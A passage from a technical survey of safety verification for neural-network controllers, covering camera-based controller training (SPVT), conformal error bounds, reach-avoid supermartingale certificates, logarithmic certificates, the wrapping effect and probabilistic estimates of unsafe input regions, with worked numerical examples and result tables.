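L_safety = (|u| + |l|) / (K − 1).

Both bounds have gradients with respect to the controller's weights, as in the reachable-set training of the previous section. The horizon K grows during training, as it does in VSRL.

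Training also samples difficult starting states more often. The program keeps a queue of the states with the highest safety loss and draws part of each training batch from it, favouring states whose bounds exceed the safety limit. The rest of the batch is random states. Harder states can replace those on which the controller improves, but without improvement a full queue stays the same. States from which no controller could be verified, such as those where the car starts too close to the edge, could therefore stay in the queue indefinitely.

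### How closely the loss follows the probability

The bound on the probability depends only on how many starting states pass. A state passes if u and l both lie within the safety limit β, but the safety loss contains no β. Take β = 1 metre and K = 11:

- With bounds of −0.9 and 0.9, the loss is 0.18 and the state passes.
- With bounds of 0 and 1.1, the loss is 0.11 and the state fails.

Training can therefore lower the average loss while fewer states pass, for example by centring a car that was already safe and letting another drift over the limit.

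The loss and the share of passing states are still linked. Call |u| + |l| the spread. Every state with a spread above 2β fails, and every state with a spread of at most β passes, so the share of failing states is at most the average spread divided by β. If the average spread is 0.1 metres, at least 90% of the states pass. A very small loss therefore guarantees a high share of passing states, but a moderate loss guarantees little. At an average spread of 1 metre, anywhere from none to nearly all of the states could fail.

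The queue partly corrects this. When choosing which queued states to train on, the program adds the amount by which each bound exceeds β, so the second state above scores 0.21 and the first 0.18. But a state enters the queue based on its safety loss alone, and the first state still ranks higher on that. Adding the excess over β to the loss would bring training closer to the quantity that verification measures.

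The safety loss penalises distance from zero, although Ma and colleagues describe it as the rate at which the reachable region changes. A car that stays exactly 0.5 metres off centre has a positive loss even though nothing changes. Penalising distance from zero suits lane keeping, but applied directly to a drone's altitude it would pull the drone to the ground, so altitude presumably enters the loss in some other form.

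### Taxiing, driving and a drone

The experiments covered four tasks. In the first, an aircraft taxis at constant speed in the flight simulator X-Plane 11, although the paper's abstract calls this task airplane landing. The second is lane following in CARLA, a driving simulator. The third is lane following with an F1Tenth car, one tenth of full size, in a miniature city. In the fourth, a drone has to fly past an obstacle in the AirSim simulator.

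| Task | Images for the generator | Image size | Safe if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 20,000 | 8 × 16 | within 12.5 m of the centre line |
| CARLA | 20,000 | 8 × 16 | within 1 m of the lane's centre |
| F1Tenth | 400, added to CARLA's | 8 × 16 | within 1 m of the lane's centre |
| Drone | 20,000 | 64 × 64 | altitude 0.2–15 m, roll and pitch at most 1.2 radians |

Ma and colleagues compared SPVT with VSRL, RESPO and SAC-RCBF. RESPO is a form of reinforcement learning that estimates which states can lead to danger, and SAC-RCBF adds a layer that enforces a safety condition on the controller's actions. SPVT's bounds were significantly higher than those of all three baselines. They report the bounds only as curves over the horizon K, without giving the values in the text. With 2,000 samples, none of the curves can rise above 0.97.

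Part of SPVT's lead may come from controllers that are easier to verify rather than safer, as with DSE on the cart-pole, because RESPO and SAC-RCBF do not train against CROWN's bounds. In 100 test runs of 200 steps per controller, SPVT kept its reward high on all four tasks and did much better than the other safe-training methods on the drone. VSRL's training failed entirely on the drone because VSRL must verify the controller over its whole input space.

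Two of the safety rules are weaker than the task names suggest. The drone's listed limits cover altitude and tilt (1.2 radians is 69 degrees) but not hitting the obstacle. The F1Tenth car's 1-metre limit corresponds to 10 metres at full size, which is several lanes wide, unless the distances are already scaled.

Replacing the generator with a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise, lowered both the reward and the safety bounds in the taxiing task. Considerable limits remain, since the images are grey and small and the generator has few latent variables.

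### Measuring the error instead of assuming it

Conformal prediction can replace the assumption about the generator with a measurement. Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, ran the system from the same starting states with the real camera and with a generator, and recorded how far apart the two runs ended up. To get a bound that holds with probability 1 − α, they sort the deviations from n pairs of runs and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 pairs and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest. The deviation between a new pair of runs is at most this value with probability at least 95%, provided the pair comes from the same distribution as the others. Widening the reachable set by this value extends the result to the real camera.

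This step needs no claim about the worst image, but the error probabilities add up. If 97% of starting states pass with the widened sets and the deviation exceeds its bound in at most 5% of runs, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 0.92. A later version of the work drops this step, limits its certificates to the generator and leaves transfer to the real system for future research.

Their generator also has no latent variables, so it produces one image per state. In CartPole, removing the latent variables reduced the width of the computed range of the safety score from 0.963 to 0.015. Much of the looseness in a method like SPVT may therefore come from its latent variables. Without them, however, the generator can't represent a change in lighting, which SPVT's worst case is meant to cover.

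Other systems split the controller in two: a network estimates a few quantities from the image, and a simpler controller acts on the estimate. Then only the estimation error needs a bound, and no generator is needed. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, bound this error from recorded runs and pass it through the dynamics as an interval.

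The error bound must hold at every step, and the simplest way to ensure this is to divide the permitted failure probability among the steps. For 95% confidence over 50 steps, each step needs 99.9% confidence, which requires at least 999 recorded runs and gives a bound close to the largest observed error. Because the error depends on the state (for example, images blur at high speed), the method divides the state space into regions and computes a separate bound for each. These regional bounds gave much smaller reachable sets than bounds that vary only with time, both for a car that uses images to climb a hill and for a small racing car with laser sensors.

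Conformal bounds are harder to use in training than SPVT's assumption about the generator, because they come from runs of one controller. A retrained controller visits different states, so it needs new recordings. SPVT's assumption concerns only the generator and the camera, so if it is true, it stays true after every update. Peper, Miao and colleagues, in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision based Autonomy*, instead address conditions that change after deployment. They represent uncertain perception as an interval MDP and adapt the guarantee to the conditions at test time.

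Better generators would narrow the gap between generator and camera but not close it. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, use latent variables that stand for physical quantities such as lighting, so a box of latent values describes a definite range of conditions. On colour images of an emergency-braking task, their generator scored 0.823 for structural similarity to real frames (1 is a perfect match), against 0.489 for an earlier generator with about 130 times as many parameters. The "real" frames came from a simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the generator to the camera. Verifying one finished controller on the greyscale version of this task, using the earlier generator, took 1,043 GPU-hours. It proved 6,536 of the starting region's 10,000 cells safe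 and found failures in the other 3,464.

Estornell and colleagues compute image bounds without a learned generator. They divide the scene into objects, such as the two arms of a double pendulum, and compute how each object's pixels move as the state changes. The resulting bounds are sound by construction, so there is no ε to estimate. They tested the method on CartPole, a pendulum and the double pendulum, where, unlike in a street scene, a few angles and positions determine the whole image.

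## Systems with random disturbances: training a controller together with a certificate

MOSAIC and the aircraft-collision method bound the probability of failure one step at a time, so a longer horizon takes more computation and usually gives a looser bound. A certificate can bound this probability over unlimited time. It is a function V that assigns a number to every state. If V has a few properties, each involving at most one step of the system, a short proof gives the bound. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, represented V as a neural network and trained it together with the controller.

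The systems have the form x' = f(x, π(x), ω), where ω is a random disturbance, such as a gust of wind, that takes a new value at each step from a known distribution. From every starting state, the controller must reach a target region with probability at least p without entering an unsafe region on the way.

### From four conditions to a probability

Žikelić and colleagues call V a reach-avoid supermartingale, after the term in probability theory for a random quantity that does not rise on average. It must satisfy four conditions:

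- V(x) ≥ 0 in every state.
- V(x) ≤ 1 in every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- For some fixed ε > 0, the average of V after one step is at most V(x) − ε. This must hold in every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

With p = 0.9, V is at most 1 at the start and at least 10 in any unsafe state. A run that fails must therefore climb from 1 to 10, although V falls on average at every step. The bound follows in three steps:

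1. Stop each run when it reaches the target or a state where V is at least 10. Every run stops sooner or later (with probability 1), because V falls by at least ε per step on average and cannot go below zero.
2. Since V falls on average until then, its average value at the stopping point is at most its value at the start, which is at most 1.
3. Let q be the probability of stopping where V is at least 10. These runs alone contribute at least 10q to the average, so 10q ≤ 1 and q is at most 10%.

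A run cannot enter an unsafe state without V reaching 10, so at least 90% of runs reach the target safely.

For example, suppose a robot must reach its dock at x = 0 and avoid a staircase at x = 4. It starts at x = 1, and each step takes it one metre closer to the dock with probability 3/4 or one metre further away with probability 1/4. Let V(x) = 2^(x−1), which is 1 at the start and 8 at the stairs. After one step from position 1, 2 or 3, the average of V is ¾ · V/2 + ¼ · 2V = 0.875V, so this one calculation proves that the fourth condition holds with ε = 0.125. The robot therefore falls down the stairs with probability at most 1/8.

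This bound is five times the exact probability, which is 2.5%. The function 2^x − 1 also satisfies the conditions and equals 15 at the stairs, so using it as V lowers the bound to 6.7%. Žikelić and colleagues make the same adjustment after training, by subtracting the smallest value of V and rescaling so that its largest value over the starting states is 1.

The guarantee holds only until the system reaches the target, so a pendulum that has come close to upright may still fall over later. If safety is the only concern, one can leave out the target, and V then bounds the probability of ever entering the unsafe region.

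### Checking a network on cells

V and the controller are both networks, and the conditions must hold in infinitely many states. Žikelić and colleagues give V an output function that is never negative, so the first condition always holds. For the others, a verifier divides the state space into a grid of cells and uses the interval rules to bound V on each cell that overlaps the starting or unsafe region. The upper bound must be at most 1 on every cell that overlaps the starting region, and the lower bound must be at least 1/(1 − p) on every cell that overlaps the unsafe region.

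The average after one step is harder to bound because it depends on the noise. At each grid point, the verifier also divides the range of possible disturbances into cells (144 in the experiments). For each noise cell, the interval rules give an upper bound on V in the next state. The verifier multiplies each bound by the probability of its cell and adds the results to get an upper bound on the average. If three noise cells have probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 and the upper bounds on V are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.4, the average is at most 0.9.

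This covers one grid point, and Lipschitz constants extend the result to the states around it. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Suppose every state is within distance τ of a grid point, and let L_V, L_f and L_π be the constants of V, the dynamics and the controller. Moving from the grid point to a nearby state changes the action by at most L_π·τ and the next state by at most L_f(L_π + 1)·τ. The value of V in the next state then changes by at most L_V·L_f(L_π + 1)·τ, and V in the current state by at most L_V·τ. So the fourth condition holds for all these states if, at the grid point x̃,

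bound on the average of V after one step < V(x̃) − τK, where K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1).

If L_V = 10, L_f = 1 and L_π = 2, then K = 40. With V(x̃) = 1 and the bound of 0.9 from above, the check passes for τ = 0.002, where the required margin is 0.08, but fails for τ = 0.01, where it is 0.4. The check covers a single step, so its looseness does not build up over a run as it does in a reachable set, but loose Lipschitz constants still require a finer grid.

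### One loss for two networks

Training starts with a controller that PPO has trained on a simple reward, +1 in the target and −1 in the unsafe region. The controller and V then train together on a loss with these terms:

- **Start:** the largest amount by which V exceeds 1 in a stored set of starting states.
- **Unsafe:** the largest amount by which V falls short of 1/(1 − p) in a stored set of unsafe states.
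- **Decrease:** the average of max(m(x) − V(x) + τK, 0) over a stored set of other states, where m(x) is the mean of V over 16 randomly drawn next states.
- **Smoothness:** a penalty on each network if its Lipschitz constant is above a chosen limit.

The start and unsafe terms train only V. The decrease term also trains the controller, which can reduce this term by choosing actions that lead to states with a lower V. V therefore acts as a measure of danger for the controller, but unlike a collision cost or an overlap with an obstacle, it adapts to the controller during training.

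The verifier then checks the conditions. It adds to the stored states the grid points that fail the decrease check and the corners of failed cells in the starting or unsafe region. Training resumes on the larger sets, and the next check uses a finer grid. The loop ends when the verifier finds a proof. If time runs out first, the answer is "unknown".

A loss of zero does not prove anything about the states between the stored ones. The loss also replaces the average over the noise with 16 draws, which can easily miss a rare gust after which V is very high. Žikelić and colleagues prove only the converse, that if the verifier accepts V and the Lipschitz constants are below their limits, then the loss tends to zero as the number of draws grows.

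The size of the loss does not estimate the failure probability either. The user chooses p before training, and the loop either proves that value or does not. Žikelić and colleagues ran the method with several values of p to find the best provable guarantee.

### The first certificates

They tested it on three tasks with two state variables each, using networks with two hidden layers of 128 units and a three-hour time limit. For comparison, they adapted an earlier method that trains a certificate for reaching the target, without considering the unsafe region, and then computes whatever safety bound follows from that certificate.

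| Task | Proved probability, earlier method | Proved probability, reach-avoid supermartingale |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | none | 90.4% |

Including the unsafe region in training clearly gives better certificates. The remaining 7% to 10% is probably mostly looseness in the certificates, at least on the linear system. That system's starting states are within 0.05 of the target and 1.15 from the nearest unsafe state, and the noise moves it by at most 0.01 per step along either axis, so a reasonable controller would hardly ever fail. The pendulum task is also easier than it sounds, because 44% of the starting region lies inside the target, where the task is already complete.

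In another experiment, the controllers were pretrained with 20 rounds of PPO instead of 100. With the controller fixed, training V alone produced no proof on any of the three tasks. Training both networks gave proved probabilities of 96.7% on the linear system and 80.9% on collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. Žikelić and colleagues describe this as repairing unsafe controllers. As with DSE, part of the gain may come from controllers that are easier to verify rather than safer, because joint training also makes them smoother. On the linear system, the controller pretrained for 20 rounds reached a higher proved probability than the one pretrained for 100 (96.7% against 93.3%), which suggests that differences of a few points are weak evidence about real safety.

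### Logarithms for high probabilities

A high p makes V steep. For p = 0.999999, V must rise from at most 1 at the start to at least a million in the unsafe region. If these regions are one unit apart, L_V is at least 999,999, and the grid has to be extremely fine. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate instead. The conditions become:

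- V(x) ≤ 0 in every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ ln(1/(1 − p)) in every unsafe state, which is 13.8 for p = 0.999999.
- The logarithm of the average of e^V after one step is at most V(x) − ε, outside the target and below the unsafe level.

If V satisfies these, e^V satisfies the original conditions, so the same proof applies. It is not enough for V itself to fall on average. If V falls by 1 with probability 0.9 and rises by 5 with probability 0.1, it falls by 0.4 on average, but the average of e^V grows fifteenfold. (The paper says that taking the logarithm after averaging makes this condition easier to satisfy, but it makes it harder.)

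The new check's advantage comes from the margin it uses around each grid point. An error of τK in V multiplies e^V by at most e^(τK), so the required margin is proportional to e^V. Take p = 0.9999, K = 20, τ = 0.001 and V = 5, so e^V is about 148.4. The new check requires the average of e^V after one step to be below 145.5. The old check, applied to e^V, would use the steepest possible slope everywhere and subtract 200. The average would then have to be below −51.6, which is impossible because e^V is always positive. Reaching 145.5 with the old check would take a grid more than 60 times finer in each dimension.

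Badings and colleagues also tightened the Lipschitz constants. The usual bound multiplies together the largest effect of each layer, as if the neuron with the largest inputs also had the most influence on the output. In their example, a network with one hidden layer of two neurons gets a bound of 10. Weighting each neuron by its influence on the output lowers it to 6. Since ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, they can also multiply the weight matrices before taking absolute values in part of the calculation, which preserves some cancellation. This lowers the bound to 4, the exact Lipschitz constant of this network. LipBaB, a specialised solver, usually needed more than 100 seconds to improve on the constant their method found in 0.2 seconds.

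The verifier also distinguishes real errors from loose bounds. If V breaks a condition at a grid point, a finer grid cannot help, so the verifier sends the failed point back to training. If V breaks the condition only after the margin for the surrounding cell is added, the verifier splits that cell and checks again.

The comparison below uses their own implementation of the original method. A probability counts as proved if at least eight of ten training runs finished within 30 minutes, except for the drone.

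| Task | State variables | Highest proved, original method | Highest proved, logarithms and tighter constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9% in 699 s | 99.9999% in 42 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | none | 99.9999% in 175 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 80% in 721 s | 99.9999% in 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 80% in 252 s | 99.9999% in 137 s |
| Triple integrator | 3 | none at 90% or above | 99.9999% in 454 s |
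| Planar robot | 3 | none | 99.99% in 400 s |
| Drone | 4 | – | 99.99% within 90 min, 5 of 10 runs |

In the harder layout, the unsafe strips lie between the starting region and the target, so the controller has to steer around them. On the original linear system, proving 80% took 47 seconds, and proving 99.9999% took no longer. These times exclude the initial PPO training, which took less than 30 seconds on the two-variable tasks.

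Badings and colleagues started from controllers that four other reinforcement-learning algorithms had trained on rewards alone. Longer reward training tended to make certification slightly slower. With one of two loss settings, the method failed on the pendulum for three of the four algorithms after a million steps of reward training. The other setting worked on the pendulum but failed on some controllers for other tasks, and they found no setting that worked for all the controllers.

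### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

Unlike MOSAIC, a certificate does not require a finite model of the system, but its verifier may still need a grid, whose size grows quickly with the number of state variables. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, calls the need for scalable methods acute. The main alternative to a grid is an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas, here a state that breaks one of the certificate's conditions. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), which trains certificates and controllers for continuous-time systems, notes that these solvers also slow down with more variables. Some solvers return false counterexamples, which lengthen training. A 2025 method for continuous-time systems took the controller as given, and its examples had only two dimensions.

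Other researchers replace the verifier with samples. Abate describes a method that uses the training samples to give a statistical guarantee for the finished certificate. According to *Training with Hard Constraints*, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables in some of these methods but does not depend on it in others.

*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) extends certificates to rules about infinite runs, which can require, for example, that a robot keep returning to its charger. A proof for one model of a system may become invalid if the system changes, and *VeRecycle* (2025) addresses how much of the guarantee still holds.

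### Choosing training scenarios from the gap between two boundaries

All the proofs above need formulas for the dynamics. Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use only recorded runs in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*. Each certificate is a boundary around a region of states that appear safe, and they use the space between two such boundaries to decide where the controller needs more training.

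The method has two training phases. In the first, PPO trains a controller from images, while a variational autoencoder learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the image from them. Prashant and Easwaran then record 1,000 runs and label each one safe or unsafe. Labelling whole runs allows safety rules that can't be checked from a single state, such as a limit on average speed. From these runs they fit two linear functions of the compressed state, B₁ and B₂. The region where B₁ is positive is a cautious estimate of the safe states, and the region where B₂ is positive is a more generous estimate that contains it.

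States inside the generous region but outside the cautious one are "tentatively unsafe". For the second phase, the algorithm finds such states in the recorded runs, adds very similar ones from the autoencoder, and looks up the starting states of the runs that passed through them. PPO then continues training from those starting states. Teuber and colleagues also started training runs in problematic states, but they used a verifier to find them.

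Prashant and Easwaran give each controller two numbers, ε₁ and ε₂, which they present as lower and upper bounds on the probability that it breaks the safety rule. The tasks are CartPole and Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Both phases lasted 100,000 episodes.

| Training | Ant: ε₁–ε₂ | CartPole: ε₁–ε₂ |
|---|---|---|
| After the first phase | 0.11–0.41 | 0.21–0.48 |
| Second phase, ordinary PPO | 0.20–0.45 | 0.21–0.43 |
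| Second phase, curriculum adversarial training | 0.09–0.24 | 0.10–0.19 |
| Second phase, states from the gap | 0.09–0.18 | 0.10–0.15 |

Choosing scenarios from the gap gave the narrowest range and the lowest upper figure on both tasks. Its average reward was within 0.02 of the best method's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Curriculum adversarial training, which disturbs the controller on purpose, came close on CartPole. It is hard to tell how reliable that difference is without spreads across training runs.

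The figures themselves are less secure than the ranking. For k unsafe runs out of N and a boundary with d adjustable numbers, Prashant and Easwaran calculate

ε = (k + d − 1 + √(2(k + d − 1)·ln(1/δ))) / N,

where δ = 0.001 is the accepted chance of error. With 50 unsafe runs out of 1,000 and d = 11, this gives 8.9%. The theorem from which they derive the formula contains a further factor, which accounts for the many ways of choosing the runs to set aside, and with that factor the result is about 13.5%. The theorem also limits the probability of a violation only from above, so it does not support reading ε₁ as a lower bound. Even the best upper figures, 0.15 and 0.18, allow far more failures than the certificates of Badings and colleagues, though for controllers that work from images and without any model of the dynamics.

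## How accurate the estimates are and what they cost

The seven cases estimate different quantities, so no single score can rank them for accuracy. The table shows the direction of each estimate's error and how much computation it requires. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Case | Quantity estimated | Direction of error | Model of the dynamics | State variables | Horizon | Network | Computing time |
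|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation robot | Unsafe share of a region, from samples | Either way | Not needed | 13 inputs | 1 decision | – | 0.05 s per estimate (ProVe: 157 s) |
| Pendulum and cart-pole (MOSAIC) | Highest failure probability in a box | Too high | Needed, with fault probabilities | 2 and 4 | 7 steps | 3 layers of 64 | 50 and 30 min |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Highest near-miss probability in a cell | Too high | Needed, with random accelerations | 4, plus the previous advisory | 40 steps | 9 networks, each 5 layers of 25 | 10 days |
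| Programs with branches (DSE) | Danger averaged over paths by volume | Either way | Needed, as code | 1 (thermostat), 4 (cart-pole) | 10–20 steps | 4,500–8,800 parameters | Under 1 h to 13 h of training |
| Unicycle and quadrotor | Overlap of reachable boxes with obstacles | Too large | Needed | 3 and 6 | 24 and 20 steps | 3 layers of 16–48 | 44.5 s of training on a 2-variable system |
| Camera controllers (SPVT) | Probability that a run is safe | Too low, with 95% confidence | Needed, plus an image generator | 2 (taxiing) | Chosen by the user | – | – |
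| Certificates | Probability of failing before reaching the target | Too high | Needed, with the noise distribution | 2–4 | Unlimited | 2 layers of 128 (first version) | 42 s to 90 min (later version) |

The times are only roughly comparable because they come from different computers and measure different jobs: one estimate for the navigation robot, the check of a finished controller for MOSAIC and the aircraft, and whole training runs for DSE. But ten days is about 17 million times as long as 0.05 seconds, and the difference in hardware explains little of that gap. The fastest estimate covers a single decision. Every method that predicts further ahead needs a model of the dynamics, and most of the systems these methods were tried on had four state variables or fewer.

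The method determines whether an estimate errs high or low, but the size of the error depends mainly on how many steps the computation covers, how many variables it has to split, and how long it runs. For the same aircraft networks, the bound on the near-miss probability was 1.0 with coarse cells and 0.0268 with fine ones. DSE's final check could not prove 22% to 38% of the cart-pole runs safe, although at most about 3% of starting states were unsafe.

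### Looseness builds up over time

Suppose a system only rotates every state by 45 degrees around the origin at each step. A square of side 1 centred on the origin stays the same size. A method that stores only upright boxes, however, has to enclose the rotated square in a new box. The square's corners now point straight up, down, left and right, each √2/2 from the centre, so the new box has side √2. The next step rotates this larger box and encloses it again. After ten steps the box has side (√2)¹⁰ = 32, and its area is 1,024 times that of the true set.

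Researchers call this the wrapping effect. It happens here without any curvature, noise or neural network. A zonotope would avoid it because it can have slanted edges and turn with the set.

Curved dynamics add an error that slanted edges do not remove. Two parallel lines that bound x² on an interval of width w must be at least w²/4 apart vertically. Between 0 and 1, for example, the curve lies between y = x and y = x − 0.25. Doubling the width of the interval quadruples the gap, so curvature adds more error to a box that wrapping has already widened.

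Ignoring the feedback between state and action can widen the computed set even more. In the earlier one-variable example, x' = x + u with u = −0.5x, the controller halves the state at every step, so a system that starts between −1 and 1 is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. If the computation treats x and u as unrelated, the stabilising actions widen the computed range by a factor of 1.5 per step, and it reaches ±58 after ten steps. CROWN avoids this within a step, but the links among the state variables are lost whenever the result is stored as a box.

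A strongly stabilising controller can shrink the sets faster than these errors enlarge them. If each step of the rotation example also halved the square's width, each computed box would be 0.71 times as wide as the one before. Two equally safe controllers can therefore get very different bounds.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) measured how error builds up on a simulated rover with three state variables. The rover's estimate of its position could be off by half a metre in each direction. The paper used two methods to compute all the states from which the rover might hit an obstacle within a given time. NNV 2.0, a popular verification toolbox, propagates sets and puts a box around the result after each step. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability stores a safety margin at every point of a fixed grid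 and updates the margins backwards in time, so it doesn't need these boxes.

| Time covered | Volume from NNV, relative to the grid method |
|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1.86 |
| 1.0 s | 2.38 |
| 1.5 s | 2.79 |
| 2.0 s | 3.15 |
| 2.5 s | 3.17 |

The excess grew with time but nearly levelled off at the end, so looseness does not always grow out of control. The grid method was also faster, taking 27 seconds on a graphics processor compared with about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores. Its weakness is that the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 points per variable, three variables needed a million points, and six would need a trillion.

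Another remedy is to bound several steps as one computation, without enclosing the states in a box after each step. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) bounds a whole run this way. This gives tighter sets than step-by-step propagation but takes more computation.

### Each extra input multiplies the cells

The navigation robot's network has 13 inputs. Cutting each one into 16 parts gives 16¹³, or about 4.5 × 10¹⁵, cells. A computer checking a billion cells per second would take 52 days to check them all. The cells would also be coarse, because a sixteenth of a laser reading's range is 0.0625, which is more than the 0.05 threshold for a close obstacle in the robot's rules.

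Adaptive splitting divides only the undecided cells. With one input, the boundary between safe and unsafe is a point, so each round leaves one undecided cell. With 13 inputs, the boundary is a 12-dimensional surface. If it runs right across the region, it touches roughly 16¹² cells, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, which is only about 16 times fewer than in a full grid with 16 cells per input.

Splitting helps far more if the decision depends on only a few inputs. If three of the 13 matter and the verifier cuts along those three, 4,096 cells give the same resolution. Real networks seldom ignore the other inputs completely, and an input that matters only slightly still widens the bounds if the verifier leaves it uncut. More cells then stay undecided on both sides of the boundary. In the aircraft study, adaptive cuts reduced the number of cells from 236 million to 12 million, a factor of about 20.

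Random sampling largely avoids this growth. For a given margin of error in percentage points, it needs the same number of states with 13 inputs as with two.

### What the hardness results mean

Complexity theory gives reason to doubt that any method can be both exact and fast on every network. Each ReLU is either on or off. Once every ReLU's setting is fixed, the network is a linear function, and a linear program can find a violation or show that none exists for those settings. But 40 ReLUs that can each be either on or off have about a trillion combinations of settings.

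As Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, deciding whether a ReLU network has any violation in a region is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because anyone can check a proposed violation quickly by running the network on it. "Complete" means that an algorithm that solved this problem quickly for every network would also yield fast algorithms for every other problem in NP, including many scheduling and routing problems.

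Computing the unsafe share exactly is #P-hard, according to Marzari and colleagues. The class #P contains counting problems, which ask how many solutions exist rather than whether one exists. Finding one violation shows that the controller can act unsafely but gives almost no information about the unsafe share. Knowing the exact share would also settle whether any violations exist, unless they have zero volume.

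Both results concern the worst cases among all possible networks, so they do not determine how long a particular controller takes to check. That time can vary widely. In one benchmark from ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for tools that verify control systems, two networks steer a robot past an obstacle to a goal. Both have two hidden layers of 64 units, but one was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other on whole sets of states. CORA, a tool that propagates curved sets related to zonotopes, proved the first safe in 412 seconds, after much splitting, and the second in 2.3 seconds.

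The results also do not rule out good approximations, since sampling can estimate the share to within a percentage point on any network. The hard part is telling a share of exactly zero from a very small one, and sampling misses rare violations in that case too.

### Listing the unsafe regions

ProVe returns the violating boxes as well as their total volume. Engineers can use such lists of boxes to retrain the controller or override it in those regions, and other methods now produce them faster. Marzari and colleagues compare an exact method with three approximate ones. PREMAP uses linear bounds, while ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe add random sampling, so their guarantees are probabilistic.

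On a network for vertical collision avoidance, the exact method took 6,352 seconds, while the approximate methods found about 90% of the unsafe region in 0.3 to 13 seconds. The comparison covers only the approximate methods for the other tasks, such as "Dubins rejoin", in which one aircraft has to join another in formation.

| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical collision avoidance | 90.8% in 12.8 s | 90.5% in 0.65 s | 90.5% in 0.3 s |
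| CartPole | 75.5% in 32 s | 76.5% in 2 s | 76.8% in 4.5 s |
| Lunar lander | 75.1% in 85 s | 76.5% in 12 s | 75.6% in 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin | 78.7% in 656 s | 85.0% in 260 s | 90.1% in 66 s |

PREMAP had no approximation error in these tests, and the sampling methods had at most 0.5%. Missing coverage is a larger problem than these errors. If a list contains only three quarters of the unsafe region, adding up its boxes gives an estimate of 3% when the true unsafe share is 4%.

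When the guarantee for each box comes from sampling, the guarantee for the whole list also weakens as the list gets longer. If every box is correct with 99.9% confidence and the errors are independent, a list of 1,000 boxes has only a 37% chance of containing no mistake. The confidence per box therefore has to be much higher, though this requires relatively few extra samples.

### Finding the boundary before cutting

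Branch and bound often wastes cuts by halving a box in the middle when the boundary lies elsewhere. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use samples to choose the cuts. Their inputs follow a normal distribution, and a "probabilistic hull" is a box whose probability under that distribution is easy to compute. The method repeats these steps:

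1. Take the undecided box with the highest probability.
2. Draw random inputs from it and keep mainly those whose outputs are close to the limit between safe and unsafe.
3. Fit a regression tree to them. The tree divides the box into smaller boxes, with cuts near the estimated boundary.
4. Check each smaller box with CROWN and mark it as safe, unsafe or undecided.

The samples are used only to choose where to split the boxes. Whether a box is safe or unsafe is always determined using CROWN, so the boxes give sound lower and upper bounds on the probability of a safe output, as in the method of Boetius and colleagues.

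Li and colleagues tested their method on nine ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs. It took 47 to 386 seconds and left a gap of 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points between the two bounds. ProbStar, an established method for ReLU networks, left gaps of 4.6 to 12.0 points. It also took longer on every network, though it ran on CPUs while the new method used a GPU. Plain branch and bound, which always halves the longest side, did not finish within two hours on any of the networks. The new method's smallest gap was on the network that had also been used to tune its settings.

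The results were much worse for a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, with gaps of 8, 23, 27 and 65 points. A 65-point gap leaves the probability of a safe output almost unknown. Part of the difference comes from stopping earlier, since the method ignored boxes with a probability below 0.001 on this task, compared with 0.00001 for the aircraft. But a lower limit would have meant many more boxes, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method still suffers from the growth with dimension in the worst case. The method also covers only single decisions, so the estimate doesn't account for the rocket's motion.

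### Controllers with memory

A controller with memory is usually a recurrent network, which summarises past observations in a list of numbers called its hidden state. An estimate of the unsafe share also has to cover hidden states, but a box around the possible ones contains mostly combinations of numbers that never occur in practice.

RNN-ProVe, the method in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, records hidden states during training and uses them to train a classifier that predicts which hidden states can occur. It then draws random hidden states, discards those the classifier labels impossible, and counts how often the controller chooses the forbidden action in the rest.

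| Navigation grid | Exact baseline | RNN-ProVe | Sampling without the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 1.44% in 223 s | 1.42% in 0.03 s | 23.9% |
| 8 × 8 | 13.0% in 1,051 s | 13.4% in 0.02 s | 21.2% |
| 16 × 16 | No result in 45 min | 0.79% in 0.02 s | 4.9% |

The classifier affects accuracy most. Without it, the estimate on the smallest grid is about 17 times too high, and drawing more samples would not help. RNN-ProVe's estimates were close to the baseline's in the cases where the baseline finished.

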